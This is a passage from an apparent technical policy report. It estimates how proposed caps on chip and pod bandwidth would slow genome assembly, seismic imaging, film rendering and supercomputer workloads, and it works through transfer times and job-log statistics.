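De novo assembly reconstructs a genome without a reference by joining overlapping reads into longer and longer stretches. The program can't divide the reads by region at the start, because their positions in the genome aren't yet known. Any read might overlap any other, and 620 million reads make about 190 quadrillion possible pairs. Assemblers avoid checking every pair by indexing short sequences that the reads have in common.

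An assembler needs the index and the network of overlaps throughout the job. For one human genome, a single server with a large memory can usually hold both, so the job needs no links to other machines. Some assemblers instead spread the network across many machines. Following a chain of overlaps then requires repeated lookups on other machines, which makes the job tightly coupled and dependent on fast links. Such a job could run inside one pod but not across several capped pods. Different people's genomes can still be assembled independently.

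Population studies have used assembly sparingly. Carss and colleagues looked for large structural changes using short reads from 490,640 people, supplemented with assemblies of only seven individuals.

### Half a million genomes at UK Biobank

UK Biobank's sequencing project produced 27.5 petabytes of data, according to *Optimizing UK biobank cloud-based research analysis platform to fine-map coronary artery disease*. That is about 56 gigabytes per participant. By the figures above, a single 128-chip pod could align and analyse the whole collection in about a year and a half if data arrived fast enough. At 125 kilobytes per second, the reads alone would take about 6,200 years to arrive.

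Few research groups could store the collection, so UK Biobank keeps it on a platform in Amazon's cloud, where approved researchers run their own programs and pay for the computing. All of Us, a US project that had released 245,388 genomes by February 2024, has a similar platform in Google's cloud. Both platforms put the computation near the data, as Gray advised, but they also do this to protect participants' privacy.

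*A haplotype reference panel constructed from 490,319 UK Biobank genomes* shows how much traffic researchers can save by extracting the data they need where it is stored. The joint call files fill 1,509 terabytes, but the researchers needed only part of the information in them. They extracted it with a small program they wrote and ran on UK Biobank's platform, then downloaded the resulting 4.1 terabytes, about 1/370 of the original, to their own computers. Even that would take 48 days to transfer at 1 megabyte per second and just over a year at 125 kilobytes per second.

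Bringing programs to the data doesn't necessarily keep traffic inside a pod. If the joint call files are on servers elsewhere in the data centre, as is usual in commercial clouds, all 1,509 terabytes could cross the pod's boundary.

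## Seismic imaging

Oil and gas companies use sound to map layers of rock before they drill. In a typical survey at sea, a ship sets off a burst of sound that travels down through the water and partly reflects wherever the rock changes. Receivers towed behind the ship record the echoes for about ten seconds, and then the ship moves on and fires again. Geophysicists call each firing a shot. *An Event-Driven Approach to Serverless Seismic Imaging in the Cloud* (Witte, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of shots at around 1,000 for a survey of a two-dimensional slice of ground and around 100,000 for a three-dimensional survey.

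A computer can process each shot separately, but the work always ends in a reduction that combines all the shots into one picture of the ground. The most detailed method repeats that reduction many times. A chip-link cap would hardly affect this work if each shot fitted inside a pod and the results went through storage. An all-traffic cap could delay it by from hours to more than a year, depending mainly on how the recordings reach the chips and how many pods share a survey.

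### Reverse time migration

Reverse time migration turns the recordings into an image of the boundaries between rocks. It starts from an estimate of how fast sound travels at every point of a grid that represents the ground. The computer then does the following for each shot:

1. It simulates the sound wave spreading out from the source, in thousands of small time steps.
2. It simulates a second wave with time running backward. Each receiver's position becomes a source that plays its recording from end to beginning, which sends the echoes back down to where they came from.
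3. At every grid point, it multiplies the two waves at each moment and adds up the products.

The last operation is a correlation. An echo begins at the moment the outgoing wave reaches a boundary, so at that place and time both waves are strong and the sum is large. If s<sub>i</sub>(x, t) is the outgoing wave of shot i at point x and time t, and r<sub>i</sub>(x, t) is the backward one, the final image is

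I(x) = Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> s<sub>i</sub>(x, t) r<sub>i</sub>(x, t).

The inner sum is the image from one shot, and computing it requires nothing from any other shot. The outer sum adds these images. Real boundaries appear in the same place in many of the images, so they reinforce one another, while much of the noise cancels out.

### Full-waveform inversion

Reverse time migration produces a blurred or misplaced image if the estimated sound speeds are wrong. Full-waveform inversion improves the estimate. It repeatedly simulates what the receivers should have recorded, compares this with what they did record, and adjusts the model of the ground to reduce the difference.

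Let m be the model, which holds the sound speed at every grid point, q<sub>i</sub> the source for shot i, and d<sub>i</sub> the recording. If F(m, q<sub>i</sub>) is the simulated recording, the total error, or misfit, is

Φ(m) = ½ Σ<sub>i</sub> ‖F(m, q<sub>i</sub>) − d<sub>i</sub>‖².

The double bars mean squaring the difference at every receiver and moment and adding up the squares (before taking a root, which the exponent cancels). To find out how to change the model, the computer needs the gradient,

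g = Σ<sub>i</sub> J<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup> (F(m, q<sub>i</sub>) − d<sub>i</sub>),

where J<sub>i</sub> describes how each simulated reading would change if the sound speed changed slightly at each point. Multiplying by its transpose, J<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup>, traces the errors back to the places that could have caused them. Programs never write out this enormous table. They run the errors backward through the ground and correlate the result with the outgoing wave, almost exactly as in reverse time migration, so a round of inversion takes roughly as much computing as one full migration. In the simplest version, the new model is m − αg, where α sets the size of the adjustment.

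This sum resembles gradient averaging in AI training, with shots in place of portions of text. Witte and colleagues point out the similarity but note one main difference: simulating waves takes far longer than running a neural network forward and backward. A seismic gradient for one three-dimensional shot takes minutes to hours, whereas a whole training step for Llama 3.1 405B took 6.2 seconds.

### Two measured runs in the cloud

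Witte and colleagues built a system on Amazon's cloud that needs no permanent cluster and no connection between the machines working on different shots. They tested it on a method closely related to full-waveform inversion. This method has the same sum over shots, but it refines the image while keeping the sound speeds fixed.

Each shot becomes a separate job. A machine starts up, downloads the recording for its shot, computes the gradient, saves it to cloud storage, posts the file's name to a queue and shuts down. Small programs pick up to ten names at a time from the queue, add those gradients, save the sum and post its name to the same queue, until only one file remains. The last of these programs updates the image. Because the adding starts as soon as two gradients are ready, little is left to do when the slowest machine finishes.

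The test used a well-known artificial data set with 1,348 shots over a two-dimensional slice of ground, and an image of about 20 million points. Going from one machine with one shot to 128 machines with 128 shots barely raised the average computing time per shot. Summing the gradients and updating the image took only seconds after the last gradient arrived. The longest delay was starting the machines, which took several minutes per round, often longer than the computing. This delay matters less for three-dimensional surveys, where each shot takes much longer to compute.

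Computing 100 gradients cost about $1.80. The researchers calculated that a fixed cluster of 100 machines would have cost over 60% more, because machines that finished early would have sat idle until the slowest was done. Using cheaper machines that Amazon can reclaim at short notice saved more money, and losing a machine only meant repeating one shot.

The same group then ran a three-dimensional reverse time migration on Microsoft's Azure cloud (Witte, Louboutin and colleagues, 2019, *Serverless seismic imaging in the cloud*). The simulated survey had 638,401 source positions near the surface and 1,500 receivers on the sea floor. Sound takes the same path in either direction, so the team could swap sources and receivers, which left 1,500 shots to simulate, each with 638,401 recordings.

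Each image took about two hours, and the whole run took about 30 hours. *Scaling through abstractions* (Louboutin, Luporini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the run used 200 machines to process 100 shots at a time, with two machines per shot, over an ordinary network without the fast links of a supercomputer. The reported cost was $10,750, but this matches the price of one machine per shot, so the actual cost may have been about twice as high.

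Neither system sent any data directly between machines working on different shots. A chip-link cap would therefore have had no effect on them, provided that the two machines sharing a shot were in the same pod. (Both runs used CPUs, which most of the proposals would not cover anyway.)

### Sending a gradient between pods

Suppose several pods share an inversion on a grid of 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 points. Each gradient has a billion numbers, or 4 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Sending it takes 67 minutes at Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit of 1 megabyte per second, and 8.9 hours at Scher and Thiergart's limit of 125 kilobytes per second.

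Based on the Azure run, the computing in one round takes roughly 30 hours. Sending 4 gigabytes over that time requires an average of 37 kilobytes per second, which is under both limits and about 3.5 million times less than ordinary training of Llama 3.1 405B needed. But the bandwidth formula assumes that computing continues during transfers, and here the pods can't start the next round until they have received the new model, which is another 4 gigabytes. Sending the first 4 gigabytes and then receiving the model adds 2.2 hours to each round at the higher limit, or about 7%. At the lower limit it adds nearly 18 hours, so the chips are idle 37% of the time.

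The update rule affects how long a pod waits for the new model. If the new value at each point depends only on that point's gradient, a pod can receive the first part of the new model while it is still sending the rest of its gradient. Where a cap counts each direction separately, this overlap nearly halves the delay. Some faster-converging methods need the entire gradient before they can update any point, so the two transfers would have to happen one after the other.

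All of this assumes that each pod adds up the gradients from its own shots before sending anything out. In the cloud systems, every machine instead saves its result to shared storage. The Azure images had 171 million points, or 0.69 gigabytes each, and 1,500 of them came to about a terabyte. If one pod did all the work and the storage were outside it, the images would take 12 days to leave at 1 megabyte per second and 95 days at 125 kilobytes per second. A design that works very well on a cheap network can therefore be a poor one under a cap on all traffic. A simple fix is to add up the images inside the pod first, which would cut the transfer time to 11 minutes or 1.5 hours.

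Geophysicists have also adopted mini-batches from AI training, using a small, changing selection of shots in each round instead of all of them. This makes the exchanges more frequent. *The upper mantle of Europe and Western Asia* (2026) describes an inversion that used earthquakes as its sources. Mini-batches cut the computing per round to about a tenth, and a grid adapted to the shape of the waves cut it by a further factor of about five. The project still took around 400,000 GPU-hours.

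Mini-batches reduce the computing in each round but not the size of the gradient, so chips in pods under a cap sit idle for a larger share of the time. If mini-batches shorten the 30-hour round to three hours, the gradient is still 4 gigabytes, and the chips would be busy only 57% of the time at the higher limit and 14% at the lower. Fewer, larger rounds might then finish sooner, even though they require more computing.

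Finer grids have the opposite effect. Halving the distance between grid points multiplies their number by eight and requires time steps half as long, so the computing per shot grows 16-fold but the gradient only eightfold. Inversions usually start with low-frequency waves, which need only a coarse grid, so the early rounds can have small gradients. Gradients are larger when the model has several properties per point. Three properties instead of one would increase the 4 gigabytes to 12.

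A verifier could easily mistake these exchanges for low-communication training, because the gradient of a language model with 2 billion parameters is also 4 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

### When one shot needs several GPUs

Shots are independent of one another, but the simulation of a single shot is tightly coupled. If several processors divide the grid, each has to tell its neighbours what the wave is doing along their shared edge at every time step. The AWS tests show how much the network matters. On machines with a faster network, using 16 for one shot instead of one made the simulation 11.3 times as fast, compared with 7.2 times on machines with a slower network. (The machines with the slower network still finished sooner overall, because they had more processor cores.)

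Dividing one shot between two capped pods would be impractically slow. If each pod took half of the billion-point grid, the face between the halves would have a million points, and a common method of calculating the wave's motion uses values from four layers on the other side. That is 16 megabytes in each direction per step, or 80 gigabytes over 5,000 steps. Sending it would take 22 hours at 1 megabyte per second and more than a week at 125 kilobytes per second, and the backward simulation would take the same time again.

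Memory is the usual reason for dividing a shot among machines. The computer simulates the outgoing wave forward in time and the second wave backward, so it needs the outgoing wave's history in reverse order. One snapshot of the billion-point grid takes 4 gigabytes, and 5,000 take 20 terabytes. Programs can save memory by keeping fewer snapshots, but each image in the Azure run still needed 600 gigabytes, so it took two machines. BSC, Barcelona's supercomputing centre, also used two nodes per shot in an older inversion of 52 shots.

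Recomputing the wave is an alternative to storing it. *Nodal Discontinuous Galerkin Simulations for Reverse-Time Migration on GPU Clusters* (2015) describes the two usual methods, saving checkpoints and reproducing the wave backward. In the AWS tests, keeping a few checkpoints and recomputing the rest cut the memory for one shot from 62 gigabytes to 5, but raised the computing time from 5 minutes to 45. *Seismic Modeling and Migration with Random Boundaries on the NEC SX-Aurora TSUBASA* (2022) describes a version of the second method that keeps only the last two snapshots and runs the wave equation backward from them. This requires one extra simulation but avoids moving a snapshot out of the GPU's memory at every step. Either method would be far better than writing snapshots to storage outside a capped pod.

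Elastic simulations are more demanding because they include sideways shaking in solid rock as well as pressure waves. Louboutin and colleagues ran one with 5.9 billion grid points. It needed at least 461 gigabytes before saving any history, and a single forward simulation took 32 machines 16 hours. They call 5,000 shots fairly standard for such a survey. Ebenstein and colleagues, who developed a system for elastic inversion on GPUs, warn that slow data movement and communication between GPUs can leave expensive hardware running far below its potential.

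Even these simulations would probably fit in a large pod. In the Italian energy company Eni's newest supercomputer, every four GPUs share 512 gigabytes of memory. At that ratio, a pod of 128 GPUs would have about 16 terabytes, enough to compute at once 27 images like those in the Azure run. A node of eight GPUs would have about 1 terabyte, enough for one image.

### Staging the recordings

The recordings are much larger than the gradients. A survey typically records several terabytes, according to Witte and colleagues. Twenty rounds of inversion would send out 80 gigabytes of gradients. Loading five terabytes of recordings would take 58 days for a single node at 1 megabyte per second, and 463 days for a pod at 125 kilobytes per second.

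Surveys have also become far denser. A trace is what one receiver records from one shot. Vyas and colleagues report that the industry went from an average of 100 traces per square kilometre in the 1980s to 10 million in the 2020s. At that density, an area of 514 square kilometres would produce about 5 billion traces. If each trace holds ten seconds of readings, taken 250 times a second and stored in four bytes each, the total is about 51 terabytes, which would take 1.6 years to transfer even at 1 megabyte per second.

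In a current commercial project off Malaysia, the data company TGS is applying elastic full-waveform inversion to recordings made in 2017 over an area of 514 square kilometres, according to Marine Technology News' *TGS to Reprocesses Seismic Data for Petronas’ Megah Discovery* (2026). TGS began the work in July 2026 and expects the final results in April 2027. A client who waits nine months for results can tolerate a few days of staging, but not a year and a half of it.

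Every round of inversion uses the same recordings, so a pod with enough disk space only has to load them once. Such a pod can contain the whole job if it can also fit at least one shot with its saved history and it processes all the shots itself. The gradients then stay inside the pod, and the only large transfer after loading is the finished model or image, so the job runs at full speed under the strictest cap. The inversion of Europe and Western Asia would have taken about 130 days on 128 GPUs of the kind it used, which is slow but feasible.

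### Energy companies' supercomputers

Companies that do seismic imaging own some of the world's largest computers. Eni's *HPC7, supercomputer at the service of energy* describes a 13,920-GPU machine that began operating in June 2026 and sustains about 571 petaflops. TOP500 (2026), a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, placed it sixth in the world and Eni's previous machine, HPC6, eighth. 翁 (2026) reported in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* that the order of the top ten was unchanged in November. Eni also uses HPC7 to study carbon dioxide storage, batteries and fusion, so seismic imaging is only part of its workload.

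TotalEnergies plans a €100 million machine, Pangea 5, for 2027. JPT's *TotalEnergies Plans Sixfold Increase in Computing Power With Pangea 5* reports that the company wants it for better seismic processing and for AI. Machines like this use the kind of GPUs that an AI agreement would likely cover.

A cap would split HPC7 into about 109 pods of 128 GPUs each. The table shows estimated times for an inversion on different numbers of chips, assuming 5 terabytes of recordings, 20 rounds, a 4-gigabyte gradient, and 30 hours of computing per round on 128 chips. The pods or nodes each get an equal share of the recordings and exchange gradients and models after every round.

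| Chips | No cap | 125 KB/s per 128-chip pod | 1 MB/s per eight-chip node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 25 days | 488 days | 30 days |
| 1,280 | 2.5 days | 64 days | 4.7 days |
| 12,800 | 6 hours | 20 days | 2.1 days |

The figure of 30 hours per round is very uncertain. The Azure run averaged 28 trillion operations per second, less than a single HPC7 GPU sustains on Linpack, the benchmark used for the TOP500 ranking. But wave simulations depend heavily on memory speed, and HPC7's listed score on a benchmark that also does is only about 1% of its Linpack score. Depending on which score is the better guide, 128 of these GPUs would take between 10 minutes and 15 hours to repeat the Azure run. The billion-point grid would take at least three and a half times as long. If rounds are shorter, the caps would cause a larger proportional slowdown.

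With one pod under the stricter limit, staging takes 95% of the time. Adding pods speeds up staging because each pod receives a smaller share of the recordings through its own connection. The exchange after each round doesn't get faster, since every pod sends and receives the full 4 gigabytes however few shots it has processed. With 100 pods, these exchanges take 15 of the 20 days.

Scheduled transfer windows would change which arrangement is best. At 400 gigabits per second, the recordings could enter a pod in under two minutes, and one pod would then finish the inversion in 25 days, the same as without a cap. Using 100 pods together would still take about 15 days if they exchanged gradients over the slow link. A company with many surveys to process would do better to give each pod its own survey. It would lose little total output, but it could no longer use the whole machine to get one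 urgent result in six hours.

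## Film rendering

Rendering calculates pictures from a three-dimensional description of a scene. Film studios do it on a render farm, a large group of computers that work on different frames at the same time. Each computer can calculate its frame without data from the others, so a cap on links between chips would hardly affect rendering. A cap on all traffic could slow it because scene files are large, but studios can use one copy of a scene for hundreds of frames.

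### Frames, layers and tiles

A 100-minute film at 24 frames per second has 144,000 frames. Disney Animation's *Filmmaking Process* gives 144,355 for *Zootopia 2*, and twice as many for the 3D version, which needs a separate image for each eye. The film is divided into 41 sequences, and each sequence into shots. A shot shows the scene from one camera setup. One chase has 80 shots in 2 minutes and 22 seconds.

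Studios usually split frames further by rendering characters and scenery as separate layers, so artists can redo one without the other. Software can also cut a frame into rectangular tiles and give each tile to a different machine, because the colour of one pixel doesn't depend on the colour of the next.

Splitting a frame doesn't split its scene data, however. *The Design and Evolution of Disney's Hyperion Renderer* (Burley, Adler and colleagues, 2018) explains that each layer still has to process the entire scene, because light bounces off the scenery onto the characters. A machine working on one tile may need an object behind the camera for the same reason. If several pods share a frame, each may therefore need its own copy of the scene.

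The farm's scheduling software runs steps in the right order. In OpenCue, one such program, a job is a collection of layers, each with a range of frames and a command to run. Frame 50 of one layer can wait for frame 50 of another without waiting for that layer's other frames.

### From scene files to a finished picture

Hyperion, the program that Burley and colleagues describe, first has to load a scene's shapes, surface textures and lights. This was already difficult for *Big Hero 6* (2014). With an older type of program, a fraction of one city block needed more than the 64 gigabytes of memory in Disney's machines. Hyperion loads an object only when a ray of light might reach it, and can discard it and load it again later.

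It then traces light backward from the camera, a method called path tracing. For each pixel, the program sends a ray into the scene, finds the first surface it hits, picks a random new direction that suits the material, and carries on from there. If L<sub>k</sub> is the light that path k contributes and there are P paths, the pixel's colour is the average,

C = (1/P) Σ<sub>k</sub> L<sub>k</sub>.

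The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of paths, so halving the graininess takes four times as many paths. Hyperion works in rounds, starting with 4 or 16 paths per pixel and rising to at most 256 per round. After each round it saves the image and a checkpoint.

Disney rarely computes enough paths to remove all the grain. A denoising program averages similar pixels, which lets artists use a quarter to an eighth as many paths. The program also reads the previous and next frames, so it can't start on a frame until all three have finished rendering. Denoising is therefore loosely coupled, but the frames can pass through ordinary storage.

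The last step is compositing, which assembles the layers into one picture. Artists often save separate images for particular lights or kinds of reflection so they can adjust the balance without rendering again. According to Burley and colleagues, the final assembly can combine hundreds of images totaling gigabytes or even terabytes.

### Render hours and hardware

Disney's *Tangled* (2010) took 11.5 million hours of rendering, according to Computer Graphics World, or about 80 hours for each of its 144,000 frames. Wētā FX, the New Zealand studio that did most of the effects for *Avatar: Fire and Ash* (2025), used about 1.25 billion hours for its final rendering on the film. *Powering a VFX Oscar winner* (2026), a befores & afters article sponsored by the chip maker AMD, reports that figure.

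The hours per image are an estimate. The Art of VFX's *Avatar* attributes 178 minutes of the film to Wētā, and fxguide's *From capture to compute* reports that the film had an image for each eye and that roughly 40% of it ran at 48 frames a second. If Wētā's shots had the same mix of frame rates, the studio delivered about 718,000 images at roughly 1,700 processor-hours each. If those are hours on one thread, a 96-core server would take about nine hours per image, since a core can usually run two threads at once.

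Published figures for the previous film, *The Way of Water* (2022), are higher but less consistent. Data Center Dynamics' *Avatar* gives 8,000 thread-hours per frame and equates this with 3,000 virtual CPUs running for an hour, although a virtual CPU is normally a single thread.

Most film rendering runs on CPUs, which a cap on AI chips would not affect. Disney used 55,000 cores for *Big Hero 6*, and CRN's *Pixar's 'Elemental' Film Required Over 150,000 AMD CPU Cores, Exec Says* reports 153,000 for *Elemental* (2023). Pixar's artists each have a GPU for interactive work but send final renders to a CPU farm, according to AMD's *From Independent Artist to Production Scale* (2026).

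GPUs are starting to take over some final rendering. *Toy Story 5* (2026) was the first feature film to use RenderMan XPU, Pixar software that renders on CPUs and GPUs together. In VFX Voice's *Toy Story 5 Embraces the Progression of Time and Technology* (2026), Pixar's Dylan Sisson said that GPUs lacked the memory for production frames ten years ago, but that Nvidia's newest generation has enough for 99% of Pixar's shots.

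In Pixar's tests, XPU was up to three times as fast as the older software on CPUs alone, and up to ten times as fast with two Nvidia workstation cards added. On a sequence from *Toy Story 5*, it was up to twice as fast on CPUs alone and up to four times as fast with the cards. Each card therefore did about as much work as one to three and a half CPU systems running the old software. If the same ratio held for Wētā's images, one card would take roughly three to nine hours per image.

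Recent workstation cards exchange data through the computer's ordinary expansion slots and have no dedicated fast links that a cap could restrict. Many would also fall below the thresholds for AI chips. A cap would mainly affect studios that rendered on data-centre GPUs, some of which are poorly suited to rendering. Nvidia's H100, for example, lacks the ray-tracing circuits in the company's graphics cards.

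### Scene data in, pictures out

Disney Animation publicly released the *Moana Island Scene*, an island from the 2016 film, so that others could test rendering software on a realistic production scene. The data for a single frame are a 45-gigabyte download, and the movement in the rest of the shot adds another 24 gigabytes. Unpacked, the two parts take up 224 gigabytes.

If the shot lasts ten seconds, or 240 frames, and a pod downloads the 69 gigabytes once, that averages 288 megabytes per frame. If the same island appears throughout a sequence as long as the *Zootopia 2* chase, its 45 gigabytes are spread over about 3,400 frames, or 13 megabytes per frame. Movement data still adds 100 megabytes per frame because every shot has its own, so keeping files for the whole sequence reduces the total only to about 113 megabytes per frame.

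A finished image of 2,048 by 1,080 pixels is 13 megabytes, at three colour values per pixel and two bytes per value. If compositing happens outside the pod and needs 50 separate images of that size per frame, 664 megabytes must leave the pod for each frame.

The table shows how long a chip must work on each frame for the link to keep up, according to the bandwidth formula. It covers Scher and Thiergart's limit for a 128-chip pod and Sarbakysh and Moskvin's suggested limit, applied here to an eight-chip node.

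| Data crossing the boundary | Per frame | Chip time needed at 125 KB/s per pod | Chip time needed at 1 MB/s per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| In: scene fetched again for every frame | 45 GB | 1.5 years | 4.2 days |
| In: scene kept for one shot | 288 MB | 82 hours | 38 minutes |
| In: island kept for a sequence | 113 MB | 32 hours | 15 minutes |
| Out: 50 images for compositing | 664 MB | 7.9 days | 1.5 hours |
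| Out: finished picture only | 13 MB | 3.8 hours | 2 minutes |

If each frame takes three to nine hours, an eight-chip node could run at full speed as long as it kept the scene for a whole shot. But under the stricter limit, the chips in a 128-chip pod would be busy only 9% to 28% of the time, even if the pod kept the island for a sequence and sent out only finished pictures.

The Moana scene is only one example, and its size depends heavily on the file format. Disney also offers a version for another rendering program as a 5.6-gigabyte download, an eighth the size of the original. The scene dates from 2016, and Disney chose it partly for its large amount of geometry. Gray's rendering task from 2003 needed only 50 megabytes of input.

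Splitting a shot across many nodes works less well under a cap. If 16 nodes shared the 240 frames, each would render 15, which takes about 18 hours at nine hours per frame. But each node would first have to load the whole scene, which would take 19 hours at 1 megabyte per second. As with seismic surveys, giving each node its own shot would avoid most of that waiting, but an urgent shot would then take over 11 days on its one node.

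Artists also revise each shot many times, and Data Center Dynamics reports an average of about 500 versions per shot at Wētā. Revisions make a stored scene more useful, since moving a lamp changes only a few bytes of input. Output is a greater problem, because 240 finished frames take 53 minutes to send at 1 megabyte per second and seven hours at 125 kilobytes per second. For most versions, a studio could instead send a compressed video, which might be 25 megabytes and take under four minutes even at the lower rate.

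Rendering programs may also read the same data repeatedly. Hyperion's prototype fetched all its textures from the network again for each batch of up to 33 million rays. The finished program keeps up to 6 gigabytes of textures in memory, mainly to reduce network traffic, but the textures for a render routinely exceed that. Fetching 6 gigabytes takes 100 minutes at 1 megabyte per second, so the pod would need to store the textures on its own disks.

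Some proposals would restrict those disks too. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* would allow each pod only the memory, fast storage and outside bandwidth it needs to serve AI models up to a fixed size. Its example is a model with about 6 trillion parameters, which takes up 6 terabytes at one byte each. Storage of that size would hold 26 copies of the Moana shot, but a major film's files are far larger. The site befores & afters reports that *Fire and Ash* used 140 petabytes, which is about 195 gigabytes for each image Wētā delivered. Much of this was probably drafts and intermediate files. Wētā FX's *Our work on Avatar* gives only 18.5 petabytes for *The Way of Water*, so the two figures may not count the same things.

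A looser limit would remove most of these difficulties. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests replacing the fast cables between server racks with connections of around 100 megabytes per second. At that speed, the Moana shot would arrive in under 12 minutes. It also suggests limits of 100 kilobytes per second, even stricter than Scher and Thiergart's, on the grounds that AI agents only need to output text.

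### Fire and water simulations

Before a studio can render fire or water, it has to simulate how they move. These simulations are tightly coupled, because each part of a fluid pushes on its neighbours. Their frames also can't run in parallel, since the flames in frame 100 depend on those in frame 99.

Most of the simulations still fit on one machine, often one with a lot of memory. Wētā's Nicholas Illingworth told befores & afters that artists first ran rough versions of a fire, which could take a couple of hours, and then ran detailed versions overnight. Wētā spread the largest simulations, including an exploding factory ship and a fire tornado 300 metres tall, over several machines. The Art of VFX reports that the film has over 2,000 water shots and 1,000 fire shots, and that Wētā developed a more efficient way to divide large water simulations among machines.

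A pod should be able to hold even large simulations in memory. If each cell of a grid needs ten four-byte numbers, a billion cells take up 40 gigabytes and eight billion take up 320. Eight H100s together have 640 gigabytes of memory.

Splitting a simulation between two capped pods would make it much slower, as it would for a seismic shot. When a billion-cell grid is split in half, each half has a million cells on the face between them. Sending one pressure value for each of those cells takes 4 seconds at 1 megabyte per second and 32 seconds at 125 kilobytes per second. If the program has to exchange pressures 100 times per frame before they settle, the transfers for a 240-frame shot take 27 hours at the higher limit and nearly nine days at the lower.

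The results can be hard to move out of a pod even when the simulation fits inside it. Saving smoke density and temperature for a billion cells, at two bytes per value, produces 4 gigabytes per frame, or 960 gigabytes for the shot. Moving that much data out at 1 megabyte per second would take 11 days. Storing only the cells that contain smoke can greatly reduce the size, but otherwise the studio would do better to render the shot in the pod that simulated it.

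### Rendering on rented machines

Studios have rendered films on distant machines for years. Disney rendered *Big Hero 6* on a farm spread over four sites in Los Angeles and San Francisco. In a 2025 art contest run by Pixar, 22 artists in 12 countries sent 569 projects to a commercial render farm, according to AMD. Each project used under three hours of computing on average.

Wētā did this on a far larger scale for *The Way of Water*. It had considered cloud computing in 2014, but the main obstacles were the cost and bandwidth of moving data. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, Wētā outgrew its Wellington data centre once it began delivering shots for the film. The studio didn't want to seek local government approval for an expansion, so it rented machines in three Amazon data centres in Australia, more than 2,000 kilometres away. TVBEurope reports that Wētā used over a million virtual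 CPUs there and 3.3 billion thread-hours.

Rendering can evidently tolerate a long distance between the artists and the machines, but the rented machines also had fast storage nearby. In NetApp's *Weta FX pushes the performance envelope for visual effects*, Wētā describes using NetApp's storage in its own buildings and a version of it in Amazon's cloud for rendering there. A cap on all traffic into and out of each pod would slow the connection to that nearby storage as much as the one to Wellington, unless the pod had its own disks.

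## How much computing demand is loosely coupled

The case for interconnect caps is stronger if much legitimate computing is loosely coupled. The best evidence comes from the job logs of shared research machines, which record how many nodes each job used and for how long. Most jobs in these logs are small, but larger jobs use most of the processor time. Many of those larger jobs would still fit inside a pod of 128 chips and keep their fast links.

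### Counting jobs and counting hours

ARCHER2, the UK's national supercomputer, has 5,860 nodes with two 64-core CPUs each, according to *Access to High Performance Computing* (2025), a specification from the UK research funder EPSRC. ARCHER2 charges users by the node-hour, the use of one node for one hour. Its *Monthly Reporting* for October to December 2025 lists one project that used 83,000 node-hours on 121,786 jobs, an average of about 40 minutes of one node's time per job. Another project used 33,000 node-hours on 32 jobs, an average of over 1,000 node-hours per job.

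Across ARCHER2 as a whole, single-node jobs made up 44% of about a million jobs but used only 9% of the charged node-hours. Jobs on more than 64 nodes made up 2.5% of the total and used 18% of the hours. (These shares assume that the job sizes in ARCHER2's tables count processor threads, 256 to a node, as they appear to.) A cap that disrupted only these larger jobs would leave over 97% of jobs unaffected but disrupt nearly a fifth of the machine's work. Node-hours are therefore the better measure of how much computing a cap would affect, though the number of jobs roughly indicates how often users would notice it.

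Simakov, White and colleagues found a similar gap on machines funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). In *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (2018), they measured use in service units, which are CPU hours adjusted for processor speed. Single-node jobs used 5% of the units in the second half of 2011 and 21% in the first nine months of 2017, when they made up over 60% of jobs. Single-core jobs used at least 3% of the units in 2017. These figures exclude the very large number of jobs run through the Open Science Grid, all of which used one core and which together used relatively little processor time.

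The rise from 5% to 21% may not mean that science became less tightly coupled. Nodes gained cores, so more work fitted on one, and some machines began to let several small jobs share a node. The largest jobs could also move to Blue Waters, an NSF supercomputer built for them. According to *Workload Analysis of Blue Waters* (2017), the machine's CPU node-hours were concentrated in jobs of 1,025 to 2,048 nodes.

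There is probably more independent work than supercomputer logs record, because researchers with independent tasks can use cheaper machines. The grid that processes data from the Large Hadron Collider has about 1.4 million cores, nearly twice as many as ARCHER2. But the Open Science Pool provides only about 307 million core-hours a year, less than the roughly 460 million that ARCHER2's single-node jobs would use in a year at the rate of late 2025.

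### Job size and coupling

A single-node job isn't always an independent task. It may be one step in a sequence, like a Folding@home work unit, or preparation for a much larger job, such as a test run or the cleaning of training data. The node's processors may also exchange data constantly, although a cap on links between pods wouldn't affect that traffic.

Large jobs can also consist of small independent tasks. The virtual drug screen described earlier ran in batches of 32 nodes, but each molecule was tested separately. *NERSC-10 Workload Analysis* (Austin, Bhimji and colleagues, 2020) covers a year of work at NERSC, a US Department of Energy computing centre. Python programs accounted for about a quarter of the jobs in 2018 but only 4.2% of the node-hours. Most of those hours came from a framework that coordinated other programs, so node counts alone would not show how closely the parts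 of such a job were linked.

How a machine allocates nodes also affects the figures. Before 2015, the NSF data contained almost no single-core jobs, partly because a user who asked for one core received a whole node. Perlmutter, NERSC's current supercomputer, still gives a user who requests one GPU all four in the node.

Measurements of network traffic would be a better guide to coupling, but job logs rarely include them. Simakov and colleagues, who had some, found that the programs with the heaviest traffic averaged more than 1 gigabyte per second in both directions combined, and that the networks did not seem to be slowing programs down. This means that the networks were fast enough for the work, but it does not show that the work could have run on slow ones. They also found that the rates at which jobs read and wrote files did not depend on job size. A small job may therefore use storage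 heavily, which matters under a cap on all traffic.

### Work that fits inside a 128-chip pod

For a cap on chip links, the share of hours used by jobs that fit inside one pod is a better measure than the single-node share. On ARCHER2, jobs of up to 64 nodes (128 CPUs) used about 82% of charged node-hours in late 2025, or 78% including uncharged time. Most of this work ran on more than one node, and much of it may have been tightly coupled.

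The corresponding share at NERSC in 2018 was much lower. Austin and colleagues report that jobs on fewer than 64 nodes used 44% of the node-hours, and jobs on 1,024 or more used 25%. None of NERSC's nodes had more than two CPUs, so at least 44% of the work would have fitted in a pod of 128. The difference between the two centres probably reflects their equipment and policies as well as researchers' needs. ARCHER2's nodes have far more cores than NERSC's had, so the same simulation can run on fewer nodes.

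Some jobs that exceed 128 chips could run on fewer, because researchers often add nodes to finish sooner. Memory is a firmer limit than speed, since a simulation that doesn't fit in a pod's memory can't run there without major changes. But jobs on Stampede, one of the largest NSF machines, used only about 19% of the available memory on average, so many of them could probably have run on fewer nodes, though more slowly.

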